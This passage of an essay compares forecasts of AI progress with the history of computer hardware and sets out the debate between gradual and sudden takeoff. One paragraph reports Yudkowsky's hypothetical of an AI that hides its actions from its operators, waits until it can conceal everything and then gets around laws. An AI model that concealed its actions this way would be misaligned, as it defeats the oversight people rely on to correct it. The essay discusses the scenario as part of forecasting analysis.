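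10 × log(5) = 7 points a year

If the return falls to 5 points per tenfold increase in computation, a developer who wants to keep gaining 7 points a year must use 25 times as much computation each year. A data center whose chips run at half the expected speed can make up the difference by buying twice as many. Extra spending could therefore offset a halving of returns in AI for much less time than it offset the slowdown in processors.

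Growth in spending may slow for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors could in principle pay for several more tenfold increases but, because they cannot be sure of the return, will probably build one system and sell what it produces before deciding on the next. Larger projects also take longer to finish, which lengthens each step.

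### Whether the gains reach all kinds of work

Multicore chips helped programs with many independent parts, and reasoning training seems to help most where a computer can check the answer. In both cases, average performance across many tasks can keep improving while some users gain little. Since 2024, a mathematician may have seen much more progress in AI than someone who wants a well-judged magazine article.

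Amdahl's law sets a firm limit on how much extra cores can speed up a given program, but no such law fixes the share of human work that AI developers can check. They may find better ways to grade essays or research plans, and a skill learned on mathematics may carry over to other subjects. How much carries over is an open question. If little does, AI will continue to improve slowly at work that is hard to check, and indexes that lean toward mathematics and programming will overstate progress for people who do that work.

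### Earlier changes of hardware

One case is a thin basis for a forecast, and the stall of 2004 was only the latest of several changes in how engineers build computers. The National Research Council committee described the earlier ones:

| Change | Approximate date | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays to vacuum tubes | 1940s | Speed, cost and energy per operation | – |
| Vacuum tubes to transistors | By the 1960s | Size, cost, power and reliability | – |
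| Separate transistors to integrated circuits | Within another decade | Speed, cost and energy per operation | – |
| Bipolar to NMOS circuits, in cheaper computers | Late 1970s | Density and cost | Speed of each gate |
| Bipolar and NMOS to CMOS circuits | Mid-1980s | Energy | Speed of each gate |
| One core to several | Mid-2000s | Throughput for a given amount of power | Clock speed, at first |

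The move to CMOS is the closest parallel to the change in 2004. Bipolar and NMOS circuits (two older ways of building gates) drew power even when they were only holding a value, and by the early 1980s heat had become a serious problem. A CMOS gate was slower, but it drew power only when switching, which even in a busy machine was only about 1 percent of the time.

Heat forced the move to CMOS in the 1980s and the move to multicore chips around 2004. Single-processor performance grew by more than 50 percent a year for 16 years after the first move, but its growth slowed after the second. CMOS gates could keep shrinking for decades, and programmers benefited without having to divide their work into parallel parts. The multicore case alone may be too pessimistic a guide to AI, just as the CMOS case alone would have been too optimistic a guide in 2004.

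Reasoning training resembles both CMOS and multicore chips. Like CMOS, it lets people use a model much as they did before, and progress sped up after it arrived. But it helps some work far more than other work, as multicore chips did, and its longer answers cost more. How much further it can improve matters more than these similarities, and we can't learn that from either comparison.

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) covers a much longer period, using six series on data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. All six grew faster than exponentially, and the difference was statistically significant. In the paper's main curve, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. If it starts at two years and shrinks by 0.07 years annually, it reaches zero after about 29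 years, when the curve goes to infinity. That is physically impossible, so such a trend has to break at some point.

Two exponential pieces joined at a bend fitted the data about as well as a smoothly accelerating curve, and scored slightly better on five of the six series. The data therefore could not separate steady acceleration from a single bend. Nagy and colleagues warned that possibly none of the curves would predict the future, and that anyone who allows one bend has no reason to rule out another. William Nordhaus's estimates, which show slow progress in the 1960s and 1970s, also suggest a bumpier path than a long smooth curve.

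Their method also makes stalls hard to see. Each series includes only record-breaking performances, so a technology that flattens disappears from the data once another overtakes it. The records come from a database published in 2006, too early to show much of what followed the end of Dennard scaling. Researchers also tend to collect century-long records for technologies that kept succeeding. The table above has the same bias, since it lists replacements that worked. According to the National Research Council committee, many of the devices engineers were developing to replace CMOS also control electrons with an energy barrier, so they will face power limits of their own.

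### AI that helps to build AI

Engineers have long used computers to design chips, so processors contributed to their own improvement. But people still chose the designs, ran the factories and solved the physical problems, and better design software did not prevent the slowdown. AI systems already write much of the code at leading laboratories, and they might eventually do the research as well.

Yudkowsky has used Moore's law to explain why this could matter. Suppose researchers thought a million times faster than people do. If chips had been doubling in density every 1.5 years because of the thinking that human engineers put in, the same thinking would now take:

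1.5 years / 1,000,000 = 47 seconds

Nobody expects a doubling every 47 seconds, because experiments and factories would take far longer. He argues that the old growth rate reflected the speed of human researchers, and that a forecast extending it assumes their speed will never change.

Christiano replies that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it, so the effect should build up gradually. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up 1.9-fold since late 2025, with AI's help as a probable cause. This looks more like a gradual buildup, though a sudden takeoff would also show a modest speedup early on.

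Amdahl's law gives another reason for caution. Suppose AI makes 70 percent of research work 20 times as fast, and the other 30 percent still depends on people or on slow experiments. The research as a whole speeds up by:

1 / (0.30 + 0.70/20) = 3.0

Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 3.3, unless it also took over some of the remaining work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further, arguing that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence. The weak results on tasks that need judgment give this view some support, since an AI that excels at measurable research could keep improving on what researchers measure without getting better at judgment. But those results are for systems from 2026, and a fully automated laboratory might work on that weakness directly.

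### Smooth progress and sudden ability

A processor benchmark measures how long a machine takes to do something it can already do. A chip that is half as fast still finishes the same program, only later. An AI test usually measures whether the model can do the task at all, and the result can change quickly from failure to success even while the underlying ability improves steadily.

Take a task with 100 steps, all of which have to go right, and suppose a model's error rate per step halves every year:

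| Year | Errors per step | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 13% |
| 3 | 1% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 61% |

A company that needs the work done would have no use for the model in the first year but might rely on it, with some checking, by the fourth, even though the rate of improvement stayed the same. A measure like METR's time horizon would show this progress as a doubling each year.

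Yudkowsky's most worrying example involves an AI that wants to hide its actions from the people who run it. While it can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing, it has reason to wait, because they would notice the rest, but it may act once it can hide everything. A small gain in ability would then completely change its behavior. He adds that laws and regulations can hold back weaker systems, so the world may see few effects until a system can get around them.

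Gradualists can answer that tasks have different thresholds. If thousands of tasks become possible at different times, the total effect is smooth, just as many separate software rewrites look like steady growth in a data center. This argument works for ordinary economic tasks, but it is less reassuring about a single ability with very large consequences, because averaging over other tasks does not reduce that ability's effect.

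### What each view predicts

The views lead to different expectations about the next few years:

| | AI indexes | Single tasks | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth succession | Steady growth, with modest bends when methods change | Rapid rises at different times for different tasks | Moves to newer methods while the total keeps growing |
| Stall | A lasting fall in the growth rate | Further gains mainly where answers are easy to check | Keeps rising for a while after progress slows |
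| Jump | A sudden rise, or no warning at all | Success on many hard tasks within a short time | A rush of money after a breakthrough |

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trend since 2024 points to a best score of about 182 in November 2027. If scores instead rose from the current record of 174 at the older, slower rate, the best score would be about 180. Revisions to the index are large enough to obscure that difference, so another year of data may not settle much unless progress nearly stops. By November 2028 the two paths would be at about 196 and 187, a difference that is easier to detect. A model two years ahead of the trend would score 28 points above it, which would be obvious without statistical analysis.

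The two-part model from Ge and colleagues allows a quicker test. In their formula, base ability and reasoning ability can each grow less than twofold after passing their inflection points, so the horizon can grow less than fourfold after June 2026. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass that limit around the middle of January 2027. METR would still need enough very long tasks to measure the result reliably.

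The choice of scale can also create or hide a jump. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the index looks like a straight line, while METR's horizon, plotted in hours, curves upward. Going from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 added about seven hours to the horizon, more than all earlier gains combined. A forecaster who expects a jump should therefore say beforehand which measure will show it and how large it will be.

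Yudkowsky's view is the hardest to test in advance. He expects world output to stay close to its usual path until AI abruptly transforms or destroys the world, so several more years of smooth growth would be only weak evidence against his view. Christiano's prediction about how quickly output will double is clearer, but nobody can check it until the economy is growing far faster than it is now.

Spending may be the least informative of the three measures. National laboratories saved up for bigger machines, which hid the slowdown in supercomputers for five years. AI companies have already committed to data centers that take years to build, so their spending could also keep rising well after returns have fallen. Spending figures could be equally poor at predicting a jump, since Yudkowsky expects a company's board to invest heavily after a result has persuaded it to.
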